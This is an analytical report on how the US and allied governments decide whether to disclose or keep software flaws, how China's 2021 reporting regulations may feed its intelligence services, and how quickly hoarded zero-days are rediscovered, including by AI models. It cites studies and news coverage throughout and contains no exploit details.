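In October 2015 the NSA published its first figure for the share of flaws it discloses. *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015) reports that the agency had historically released "more than 91 percent" of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the remaining 9 percent before the agency told them, and the agency had withheld the rest for national security reasons.

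Descriptions of the figure soon changed. On 7 November the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, said it covered only the previous year, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015). A few days later The Japan Times described it as the share of the most serious flaws. The original claim and these two differ, and the public cannot check any of them.

According to a smaller figure leaked from the White House in 2016, the government kept "only about two" of about 100 flaws that the White House reviewed in one year, probably 2015. A former official who worked on the process later cited the figure in his own articles, which Healey took as a sign that it was right. Healey estimated that the government kept dozens of flaws a year before the 2014 reform and fewer than ten a year after it. If so, bringing in other departments made a big difference, and this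 is the best evidence that the process restrains the government. But his estimate depends on a leak and on the 91 percent figure being roughly accurate.

ODNI published the first official count of flaws, rather than a percentage, near the end of President Biden's term. According to its one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. The board was reviewing 29 of them for the first time and had kept the other ten secret in earlier years.

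Congress also asked how many of the disclosed flaws the makers had patched. ODNI answered that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Yet the charter expects the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up with the maker so that the board can judge the response. Either the agencies skip this step or nobody adds up the results.

The count was the only one the government had released when Zetter wrote about it in early 2025, although ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018. No figure for a later year seems to have appeared.

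### Why a high share says little

Nobody outside the government knows how many flaws the percentages apply to. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the other 9 percent could be 1 flaw, 10 or 1,000. ODNI's 2023 count doesn't help, because it covers only disclosures. Its 29 first-time disclosures would mean that the government had newly kept about three flaws if it still disclosed 91 percent, but 29 if it now disclosed only half.

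The hoard can also grow while the share of flaws disclosed stays the same. An agency that finds 100 flaws a year and discloses 91 percent keeps nine. If AI models let it find 10,000, the same percentage leaves it with 900. The board would struggle well before the number of flaws reached 10,000 a year. It reviewed about 100 in a year under Obama, and at that pace it would need about a century to review the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in about two months this spring.

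The share also leaves out flaws that never went through review. The NSA's figure covers products made or used in the United States, so it omits, in Healey's example, flaws in TopSec, a Chinese firewall brand for which the Shadow Brokers also published exploits. Few Americans use TopSec, so keeping those flaws secret posed little risk to Americans, but it left any Chinese hospital behind a TopSec firewall exposed. A senior NSA official also said in 2016 that the small share the agency keeps secret excludes flaws it considers trivial and flaws in software that the maker no longer updates.

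The share of flaws disclosed also doesn't account for how long agencies hold them first. Suppose an agency discloses every flaw it finds, but uses 20 of each year's discoveries for five years before disclosing them. Its disclosure share would eventually be 100 percent, yet it would hold 100 working zero-days at any moment. The ten flaws that the board reconsidered in fiscal 2023 were delayed disclosures of this kind. They made up about a quarter of that year's disclosures, and ODNI didn't say how long the agencies had held them.

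The same arithmetic affects estimates of the American stockpile. Healey put it in the dozens, with moderate confidence, partly by assuming that an unused flaw has a half-life of about twelve months. That means an average life of roughly a year and a half, so if the government kept five new flaws a year, it would hold about seven at a time. But Zetter cites a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which one set of flaws generally survived for seven years or more. With a seven-year life, the same rate would give a stockpile of 35. If the government kept 30 a year, it would hold about 43 under the first assumption and 210 under the second.

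The few flaws an agency keeps secret are unlikely to be minor, so even two in a hundred may account for much of the risk.

The officials may still have been honest. Healey argued that if the NSA and its rivals were all keeping hundreds of flaws a year, security companies would have caught far more than the 40 to 54 zero-days they counted in attacks in 2015. This is a reasonable argument that no stockpile of thousands existed, though such counts do not include unused flaws.

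### Britain, Canada and Australia

In 2016 Healey knew of no country except the United States that had a review process. The nearest thing he found was an announcement by GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, that it had told makers about 20 flaws so far that year. He urged other democracies that hack, including Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia, to adopt a process like the American one. Canada, Australia and Britain have since published their rules.

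GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the British process in November 2018. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from IPCO, the watchdog that oversees British surveillance, describes how it works. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw. An Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, decides whether to disclose it and can include other departments when needed. The board can refer cases to an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive. Everyone is supposed to start from the view that disclosure is in the national interest. According to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, officials review every decision within twelve months.

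*The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from an industry coalition called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, welcomed Britain's decision to publish its process but objected that the people deciding seemed to come almost entirely from the intelligence community. The American board has permanent members from the departments responsible for banks, trade and energy, while representatives for hospitals or banks attend the British board only if it sees a need.

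Britain has stronger outside checks than the United States. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner began overseeing the British process at the request of GCHQ's director. This oversight gained a legal basis in December 2022, according to *The Equities Process*, published by the Commissioner's office (IPCO). IPCO reported that in 2019 its inspectors visited twice, watched the Equity Board at work and recommended changes to the way officials decide. No independent inspector is known to sit in on the equivalent American meetings.

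Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) decides in-house which flaws to keep secret, through a board co-chaired by a director general from its defensive branch and one from its spying branch. Federal police and the domestic intelligence service also have seats. The board works by consensus, so neither branch can outvote the other, and the agency's chief settles disputes that lower-level officials cannot resolve. Members must consider which adversaries could use the flaw against Canada and whether the maker is able and willing to fix it. CSE can postpone a disclosure if it thinks releasing the flaw would raise the risk to Canadians. It also considers whether an ally supplied the flaw and has already assessed it under a similar process, so a flaw shared between allies could get only one full review, by the country that found it and wanted to use it.

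The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) describes its position in *Responsible release principles* as "when we find a weakness, we disclose it", and then explains the exceptions. If technical experts recommend keeping a flaw secret, senior managers decide. ASD promises to disclose any flaw that a malicious actor is likely to find and exploit, which is a firmer commitment than Daniel's open question. Each year it reports every decision to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, and sends a copy to the defence minister.

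| Country | Who decides | Who checks from outside | What is in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A board from ten departments and agencies | Congress's intelligence committees | Reports to Congress and a public count |
| Britain | GCHQ, mainly through its defensive arm | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The commissioner's oversight |
| Canada | CSE's defensive and spying branches, with police and domestic intelligence | An independent review agency and a committee of parliamentarians | The watchdogs' powers, but not the rules for deciding |
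| Australia | ASD's own experts and managers | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | The watchdog's powers, but not the rules for deciding |

The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia do not regularly publish how many flaws they keep. Each country's criteria also mainly protect that country. Canadian officials consider what Canadians use, Australian officials aim to keep Australians safe, and the NSA counted flaws in products made or used in the United States. Britain also considers its allies. A hospital in Brazil benefits when one of these agencies reports a flaw in software the hospital also uses, but no one on the agencies' review boards is responsible for representing its interests.

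### What a president can change

Almost all of the American process is policy rather than law. No statute obliges an agency to submit a flaw to the board or to disclose one, and the president can rewrite or withdraw the charter. Congress put only reporting requirements into law. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the director of national intelligence to tell the intelligence committees each year how many flaws went to the board, how many the government disclosed, and how many flaws agencies excluded from review. An unclassified appendix, which the director has had to make public since a 2022 amendment, must give the number disclosed and the number patched, but need not give the number kept secret.

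Congress anticipated that the executive might replace the charter, so the law also applies to "any successor document". An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit must explain the change to the committees within 30 days of making it, but doesn't need their approval.

Zetter reported in early 2025 that the incoming Trump administration had promised more hacking operations. Healey told her he could easily imagine officials reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. If ODNI published the yearly count, a sharp fall in disclosures could reveal such a change.

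## What does China do with the flaws its researchers find?

Chinese regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021, the RMSV, require companies to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days. Few companies can write and test a patch in that time. In the United States, the American board reviews flaws that government agencies find, but private companies have no general duty to tell the government about flaws in their own products.

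### What the regulations require

China's internet regulator, industry ministry and police ministry issued the RMSV together. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reprints the full text in English.

Article 7 requires "network product providers", meaning makers of hardware and software, to verify any flaw they learn of in their products, assess how much harm it could do, fix it, and tell users how to protect themselves. Within two days they must also file a report on the industry ministry's online platform, giving the product's model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could cause. They don't have to submit a working exploit, though a skilled team could often build one from that description.

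Organisations that run networks, such as banks and railways, have a lighter duty. Article 8 requires them to fix flaws in their own systems but not to inform the ministry.

Independent researchers have no duty to report flaws. Article 6 encourages them to tell the maker, and Article 10 encourages them to tell the state and names four places to do it. One of the four is a database belonging to the China Information Technology Evaluation Center. Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* identifies the center as an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service. A flaw reported only to a Chinese maker should still reach the state, because the maker then has two days to inform the industry ministry.

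American descriptions of China's reporting rule are often broader than its text. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), for example, says that companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover.

Article 9 bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, exaggerating its danger or releasing tools to exploit it. Someone who thinks the public needs an earlier warning must discuss it with the maker and apply to the industry and police ministries, which decide whether to publish. During major national events, nobody may publish details of a flaw without police consent. Article 9 also forbids sharing an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the maker. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore tell Microsoft about an undisclosed flaw in Windows, but not a foreign bank that uses Windows or a foreign government's cybersecurity agency.

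The fines are small for a large company. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that a maker gets a warning if it fails to report a flaw. If it still refuses, or if serious harm follows, it is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $8,000 to $80,000). A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that China revised the underlying Cybersecurity Law in 2025, so the amounts may have changed.

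Losing the government's favour can hurt a company more than a fine. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in perhaps a tenth of the world's digital systems, and privately told the foundation that maintains it. A month later the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Scott and colleagues could not establish whether the ministry relied on the RMSV or on a clause in Alibaba's contract, but a source told them the contract was more likely. Either way, other Chinese companies could see that following normal international practice had got Alibaba into trouble.

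### How reports reach State Security

The industry ministry does not run hacking operations. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), another Atlantic Council study, traces where the ministry's vulnerability reports go next, using Chinese regulations, membership lists and procurement records.

Article 7 requires the ministry's platform to pass each report on at once to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. The police ministry hacks targets inside China. CNCERT/CC keeps its own database and shares it with partner organisations, which are supposed to use the information to protect their customers. One partner is the Beijing office of State Security's 13th Bureau. Another is Topsec, the firewall company whose products the NSA had exploits for. Cary and Del Rosso describe Topsec as a contractor to the Chinese military connected to the hack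 of the American health insurer Anthem.

The rules and membership lists show that State Security can receive the reports, but not what it does with them. Cary and Del Rosso could not trace any flaw from a company's report to an attack. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in to the ministry's platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

State Security also gets flaws more directly, from companies that partner with the evaluation centre's database, usually called CNNVD. The database had 151 partner companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company that wants the top tier of membership must employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all members and got 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These are quotas, so the true number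 could be higher, or lower if the centre doesn't enforce them.

Cary and Del Rosso judge that State Security "almost certainly" evaluates these flaws for hacking, and it is hard to see why an intelligence service would collect them without doing so. They also found that every flaw CNNVD publishes has already been made public elsewhere, so the members' submissions add nothing visible to it. State Security may be withholding the submitted flaws, or the companies may also report them to the makers, who would then announce them.

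Under Article 7 the maker already knows about the flaw and is supposed to be fixing it, so the state gets only a head start, not a lasting hoard. Cary and Del Rosso cite nine days as the usual time between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. A state that relied on such reports would need a constant supply of new ones, and would do best against targets that install patches late. The flaws that State Security's partner companies find in other people's products could last much longer, since the regulations only encourage those companies to tell the maker.

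### Do the reports feed hacking?

In November 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, compared the dates on which CNNVD and its American counterpart had published 17,940 flaws over two years. CNNVD was usually faster, taking 13 days on average against 33. But it took more than four weeks to publish 268 flaws that the American database had published within six days. About 43% of these were high-severity, compared with a third of all flaws. When Cisco announced several flaws on one day in April 2017, CNNVD published the minor ones after 42 days and the others after 148. CNNVD took 57 days to publish a flaw in Microsoft Office that a suspected Chinese group was meanwhile using against financial firms in Russia and Central Asia.

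Recorded Future concluded that State Security "likely" held back dangerous flaws to assess them or to protect operations in progress. The evidence is a correlation, and one part of it is weak. Of 32 flaws exploited by Chinese hacking groups' tools, the American database had published 31 first, which Recorded Future considered almost impossible by chance. But China's database, CNNVD, had published 30 of the 32 within six days, so there was little delay to explain. The American database was also first for 11 of 13 flaws exploited by NSA-linked tools, which suggests that American officials tend to quickly publish the flaws that spies use. All the flaws in the study were also already public, so although delaying them left Chinese users uninformed, it doesn't show that State Security had learned of them before the makers did.

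CNNVD's response strengthens the suspicion. According to Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, CNNVD later changed the publication dates of the suspicious flaws. iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them* gives the number as at least 267. Embarrassment might explain the changes as well as guilt does, but an agency with an innocent reason for the delays could have stated that reason.

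Microsoft's annual security report for 2022 described a rise in the number of zero-days that Chinese state groups used after the RMSV, and said the rise was likely a result of the regulations. Duo, a security company's news site, quotes the report as calling the RMSV "a major step in the use of zero-day exploits as a state priority". The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that fears of stockpiling had probably come true. But Microsoft had observed a correlation over less than a year, and Cary and Del Rosso, who share its suspicions, say that is too little data to establish a trend.

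Later counts fell. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* counts twelve zero-days in Chinese operations in 2023 and five in 2024, and attributes to China only ten of the 104 that analysts had identified worldwide by the time it was published in 2025. Recorded Future suggests that China may be saving its best flaws for a crisis, but acknowledges that outsiders may be seeing less of what China uses. Analysts have now read both a rise and a fall in use as signs that the regulations were helping Chinese hackers. Unless someone says in advance what pattern would count against that theory, these totals are weak evidence either way.

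One foreign company that obeyed the RMSV told Cary and Del Rosso that the Chinese platform sent it no reports about flaws other people had found in its products, and that the number of reports reaching it from China fell sharply. They also found that new entries in CNCERT/CC's public list of flaws in industrial control systems, which run things like power stations and water works, fell from a few hundred a year to ten in 2022. Both facts could mean that the state is keeping flaws to itself, or that a ministry is failing to process the reports it receives. One company's experience is also weak evidence.

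### From Pwn2Own to the Tianfu Cup

Until 2017 Chinese teams regularly won Pwn2Own, an international contest in which hackers break into popular products for prize money and the makers then fix the flaws. That year the police ministry stopped researchers from travelling to such events. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, said flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Another company, Chaitin, told a newspaper it would now give priority to submitting its finds to CNNVD, the Ministry of State Security's database.

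The Tianfu Cup, a contest held in China, gave the teams somewhere else to compete. The best evidence about what happened to the flaws found there comes from the leaked files of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor. In one chat, according to Insurance Journal (2025), employees mentioned a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. Scott and colleagues also cite a 2021 MIT Technology Review article about how China used a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority.

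The chats come much closer to showing a mechanism than the publication dates do. If the files are genuine, people in the business believed that the police held the flaws found at the contest and might hand them out. The chats don't show how often that happened, or how long the products' makers waited to be told.

The contests have since become more secretive. Recorded Future notes that the Tianfu Cup had no public event in 2024. The Matrix Cup, a newer contest, offered $2.75 million in prizes that year, nearly twice as much as Pwn2Own, and its organisers released almost nothing about the exploits teams used.

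### The SharePoint inquiry

Microsoft runs a partner programme that gives selected security companies, some of them Chinese, details of flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day.

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Microsoft told its partners about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The patch it released on 8 July turned out to be incomplete. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, the day of the last notice. The attacks spread to more than 400 systems, including some at the US Department of Energy.

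Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. The dates are suspicious but don't prove a leak. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves or learned of it after the contest in May. The RMSV might also have required Microsoft to tell the Chinese government about it. Cary and Del Rosso read its two-day rule as covering any company that does business in China, though Scott and colleagues think the text leaves it unclear whether multinationals are covered.

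According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech from the programme in 2012 for leaking code that showed how to exploit a Windows flaw. That was nine years before the RMSV, so a partner's information can get out without the regulations.

On 20 August 2025 Microsoft restricted the vulnerability information it shares with Chinese companies, as FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) reported. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, explains that partners in any country that makes companies report flaws to the government now get a written description without sample exploit code. Microsoft didn't need to prove a leak to make this change, because a partner that must report flaws to its government may not be able to keep Microsoft's secrets even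 if it wants to.

### Chinese researchers still report abroad

If the RMSV had diverted China's discoveries to the state, foreign makers should have received far fewer Chinese reports. Scott and colleagues checked for this drop in the public credits that Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and Red Hat give to people who report flaws. They compared the number of credits before and after each of three dates: when China published a draft law with the reporting rule in July 2020, when it issued the RMSV a year later, and when the RMSV took effect.

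Apple's and VMware's credits to Chinese organisations did not change significantly. F5's list had no identifiable Chinese contributors to begin with. Red Hat's credits to Chinese organisations fell sharply only once, in 2017, which was too early to be connected.

Only Microsoft's credits to Chinese researchers fell at the right time for a Chinese draft law to be the cause, from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. Over the following months they averaged 61% below what a statistical model predicted from everyone else's credits. Almost all of the fall was due to one company, Qihoo 360, which earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo 360 on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies on it. The American sanction is therefore a better explanation than the draft law, particularly as two other Chinese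 companies more than doubled their reports. Microsoft's uncredited reports also rose at about the same time, so it may have continued for a while to fix flaws that Qihoo 360 found without naming the company.

This study has two limits. It ended in 2022, before many of the flaws that Chinese researchers had found under the new rules became public. More importantly, a count of reports to makers can't show the head start. A Chinese researcher can tell both Apple and CNNVD about a flaw on the same day, and Apple's credits would look the same as they did before the RMSV. As Cary told Duo, the government is "piggybacking" on the rewards that private companies pay researchers. The study is evidence against the stronger claim that China has cut the rest of the world off from its researchers.

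The regulations may also work less smoothly than their critics fear. Besides the gaps Ding pointed out, they don't explain how closely a researcher must be tied to a company before the company's duties apply, or who should report a flaw in free software that many organisations maintain together. Scott and colleagues suspect the vagueness is partly deliberate, since it lets officials enforce the rules when it suits them. Cary and Del Rosso see signs of bureaucratic muddle, because the compulsory system now undercuts the state's older voluntary ones. They add that the system probably helps Chinese defenders, if security companies can use the reports to detect attacks before a patch exists.

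Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave the Chinese government a new reason to hold flaws back. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, checked whether it had done so, because he uses Chinese companies as a comparison group for the companies that Anthropic gave the model to. He found no sign of a tighter policy. China did not amend the RMSV. In the six months after the launch, Chinese makers published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46 in the previous six. The share published through independent bodies, which don't need the maker's consent, stayed at about three-fifths. Slightly more outside researchers earned credits than before, although they would have had less reason to study Chinese products if their finds no longer became public.

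Mosk says that this cannot rule out flaws that officials withheld from every public database. His figures also cover flaws in Chinese products, such as Huawei's and Tenda's. China has the strongest reason to fix those flaws, because its own people use the products. The figures could be the same even if the government had started to hoard the flaws its researchers find in Windows or the iPhone.

### AI finds under the RMSV

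China has wanted to automate the search for flaws since well before Mythos Preview. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed contests, first held in 2017, for software that finds, exploits and patches flaws without human help.

In April 2026 the security arm of Zhou's company, 360, said that its AI system had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws. According to SecurityWeek, more than 50 were high-severity, and the system had contributed to about half of the flaws that 360 identified at the Tianfu Cup, which 360 won when the contest returned that year. Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) adds that the system found flaws in Microsoft Office and in OpenClaw, a free tool for building AI agents. But OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that other researchers had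 been credited with some of the flaws, and that experts thought the system sped up separate stages of the work but did not reason through it as Anthropic said its own model could.

In June, 360 announced a more ambitious tool, Tulongfeng, and a larger total of 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, according to Quartz (2026). Zhou said that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". He also conceded that his tool was 20 to 30% behind American models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). By August, Z.ai was also claiming to have found thousands of flaws.

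360 doesn't make Microsoft Office, so on a plain reading Article 7 of the RMSV doesn't apply to flaws it finds there. The regulations encourage the company to tell Microsoft and the state, but don't require it to tell either. They forbid it to publish a flaw before Microsoft has a fix, or to share it with any foreigner except Microsoft. 360 could therefore legally tell only State Security. Alibaba's experience suggests that telling only Microsoft would be unwise, and 360's public record of reporting to Microsoft largely ended in 2020. Chinese authorities confirmed 105 of the flaws, so some government body has evidently seen at least those.

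A Chinese company would also find it hard to copy Project Glasswing. 360 could sell its tool abroad, but it could not send a list of unpatched flaws to a foreign bank or coordinating body.

AI makes the head start more valuable, because an intelligence service no longer has to spend much of the time before a patch building an exploit by hand. It also makes the volume of reports harder for the Ministry of State Security to handle. If every Chinese software maker uses AI to search its own products for flaws, the ministry will need its own AI models to pick out the useful reports.

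### Russia

Russia relies more on the market, where brokers buy exploits for the state. Researchers there can choose whether to sell. Brokers have no reason to publish a list of suppliers like the one Cary and Del Rosso used to count State Security's partners, so outsiders know even less about how many flaws the Russian state holds.

Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control runs an official database of flaws. Recorded Future's *Pavlov's Digital House*, from 2018, called it slow and incomplete, and said its likely purpose was to help the state control technology companies and users. Few Russian makers report through the international system. Mosk found only ten with any entries there between January 2024 and October 2026, while several others published only in the Russian database. The Chinese state, by contrast, has put its collection system into published law, so researchers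 abroad can debate how well it works.

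## How long does a hoarded flaw stay secret, and does AI shorten that time?

A government that hoards a flaw is betting that nobody else will find it soon. Daniel's list has American officials estimate the chance that someone will, and the "nobody but us" argument depends on that chance being small. Two research teams tried to measure it in 2017. One is usually quoted as finding that outsiders discover about 6% of secret flaws in a year, while the other found rates of 11 to 22% in widely used products. AI models have since made searching for flaws much cheaper, so both estimates are probably too low now.

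### Two estimates from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examined a private group's collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, built up between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders rarely get access to such a collection. Over those 14 years, other people made about 40% of the underlying flaws public.

More than half of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers could not simply average the lifetimes. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software predicted which exploits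 would last, though with so few exploits the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The head of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, gave a figure of about one year for exploits in general, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Bought flaws are also the most likely to avoid the American board's review.

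The RAND study's better-known figure is that, in the median year, outsiders found and published 5.76% of the flaws in the stock. In the median 90 days, they found under 1%. These rates seem too low for flaws that last 6.9 years on average. Ablon and Bogart's model assumes that a flaw runs the same risk of exposure every year, so an average life of 6.9 years implies that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, of flaws come out each year. The median is probably lower because the yearly figures varied a lot, and a median gives no extra weight to the worst years. The yearly calculation also included flaws whose status nobody knew and some that had vanished when programmers rewrote the code. The 5.76% figure may therefore be only about half the average risk, even for the period the study covers.

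Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied 2,679 records of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. The team looked for flaws that two different parties had reported before the maker published a patch. The share was 12.7% overall, 10.8% in Chrome, 14% in Firefox and 21.9% in Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first.

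Their method misses some rediscoveries. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count stops after a few weeks or months. Software makers also don't always record a second report. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The method can also overcount independent rediscoveries, because some bounty hunters report one flaw under several names and researchers follow one another to promising code.

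In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes in the first version of the team's paper, soon after it appeared. In the revised paper, the team removed duplicates that Google's automatic testing tools had generated, which cut the Chrome and Firefox rediscovery rates by about three percentage points. It also dropped the July version's claim that rediscovered American government flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days seen in use each year. Nobody outside government knows how the flaws that agencies keep differ from ordinary ones.

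Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the flaws they sampled. RAND's came from professionals who wanted working exploits and may have searched where others did not. About 60% were in closed products, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues used flaws in open-source software that many people search for bounties, and only those that someone had chosen to report, which were probably easier to find. They also counted any two people finding the same flaw, whereas RAND counted only cases where the public found a flaw that one private group already had. RAND's figure is therefore the better guide to a carefully chosen stockpile, and the higher rates are a better guide to flaws in popular software that many people are examining at once.

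Neither study measured how often a rival service finds the same flaw and says nothing, which is what a government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed this out at the time. Ablon and Bogart thought that overlap between two secret groups could be higher than their figure, because such groups use similar methods and want similar targets, or lower, because they stop looking once they have a few ways into a product. The leaked NSA exploits give slight evidence of how often flaws overlap. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already used one in attacks, and the product's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the leak contained.

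### A stockpile of fifty

Suppose an agency holds 50 flaws, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being rediscovered in any given year. On average, 50*p* of them will be rediscovered in the first year. The chance of at least one rediscovery that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50, and the median time a flaw stays secret is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*) years.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Flaws lost in the first year | Still secret after five years | Median secret life |
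|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median year) | about 3 | 37 | about 12 years |
| 13.5% (implied by RAND's average life) | about 7 | 24 | about 5 years |
| 30% (an assumption) | 15 | 8 | under 2 years |

Even at 5.7%, the agency has about a 95% chance of losing at least one flaw within a year. An official can be right that each flaw on the list is unlikely to come out, but would almost certainly be wrong to expect all of them to stay secret.

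The 30% is an assumption, chosen to show the effect of a much faster search. Nobody has measured how quickly outsiders now find the flaws a government keeps secret.

Real flaws are not independent either. If the 50 came in ten clusters of five, each in one piece of software and likely to be exposed together, the agency would still lose about three a year on average, but the losses would be rarer and larger. At 5.7% a year, the chance of losing any in a given year would be only about 44%. AI probably makes losses more clustered, because people can use a new model to search everybody's code in the weeks after its release.

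If 30% of the flaws reached someone else each year, about 3% would do so between monthly reviews, compared with 30% between the American board's yearly reviews.

### Do AI models find the same flaws?

People who use similar models to search the same program may well find the same flaws. In April 2026, a participant on a mailing list for open-source security argued that people should treat any flaw a language model finds as already public. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, supported this, reporting that independent groups using AI were submitting the same flaws before fixes were out. greg k-h (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, was seeing such duplicates within a few days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were being reported more than once.

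That third is the share of reported flaws that somebody reports twice, probably over a short period, and a reported flaw is by definition one that somebody could find. It therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the 30% assumption and isn't good support for it. The 12.7% from 2017 is a better comparison, and by that measure the rate has more than doubled.

Controlled tests suggest that the overlap between models is large for some flaws and small for others. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three tries each at six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so that result is best treated as a minimum. Two months later, *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheap models on flaws that AI had already found in real software.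 Together the models could find most of these flaws again, though no single run did. Repeated scans helped, and dividing the scans among different models helped more, because the models did not all miss the same flaws.

The most useful result for a hoarder comes from *PROBE* (2026), which compared bugs found by AI agents with bugs people had found in the same software. Across 28 types of bug, separate runs of one OpenAI model typically agreed with one another about six times as much as with the human list. Another model found a bug 87% of the time when the first had found it in all nine of its runs, and 5% of the time when the first had missed it in all nine. Chance alone would have given 12 to 17%.

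AI threatens the secrecy of some flaws more than others. A flaw that a skilled person found years ago by an unusual route may stay hidden for a long time. But if an agency's own model finds a flaw on every run, anybody with a similar model can probably find it too, including the Chinese companies whose finds can reach the Ministry of State Security. An agency that restocks with AI will therefore probably fill its stockpile with the flaws least likely to stay secret.

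Some evidence suggests that rivals using AI could still miss some flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had models scan the same JavaScript code five times. Of the known flaws they found, 85% turned up in all five scans. Of the reports that matched nothing on the reference list, only 14% did, and about half appeared just once. Many of those may have been false alarms, but any real flaws among them would be hard for a second searcher to find. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated team of agents searched 15 open-source projects and found largely different flaws from agents working on separate assignments. An agency with a better search strategy or far more computing power might therefore still find flaws that others miss. Before deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, it could also run every model its rivals can get over the same code many times, and treat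 a flaw that comes up repeatedly as failing the "nobody but us" test.

### What happened when defenders searched first

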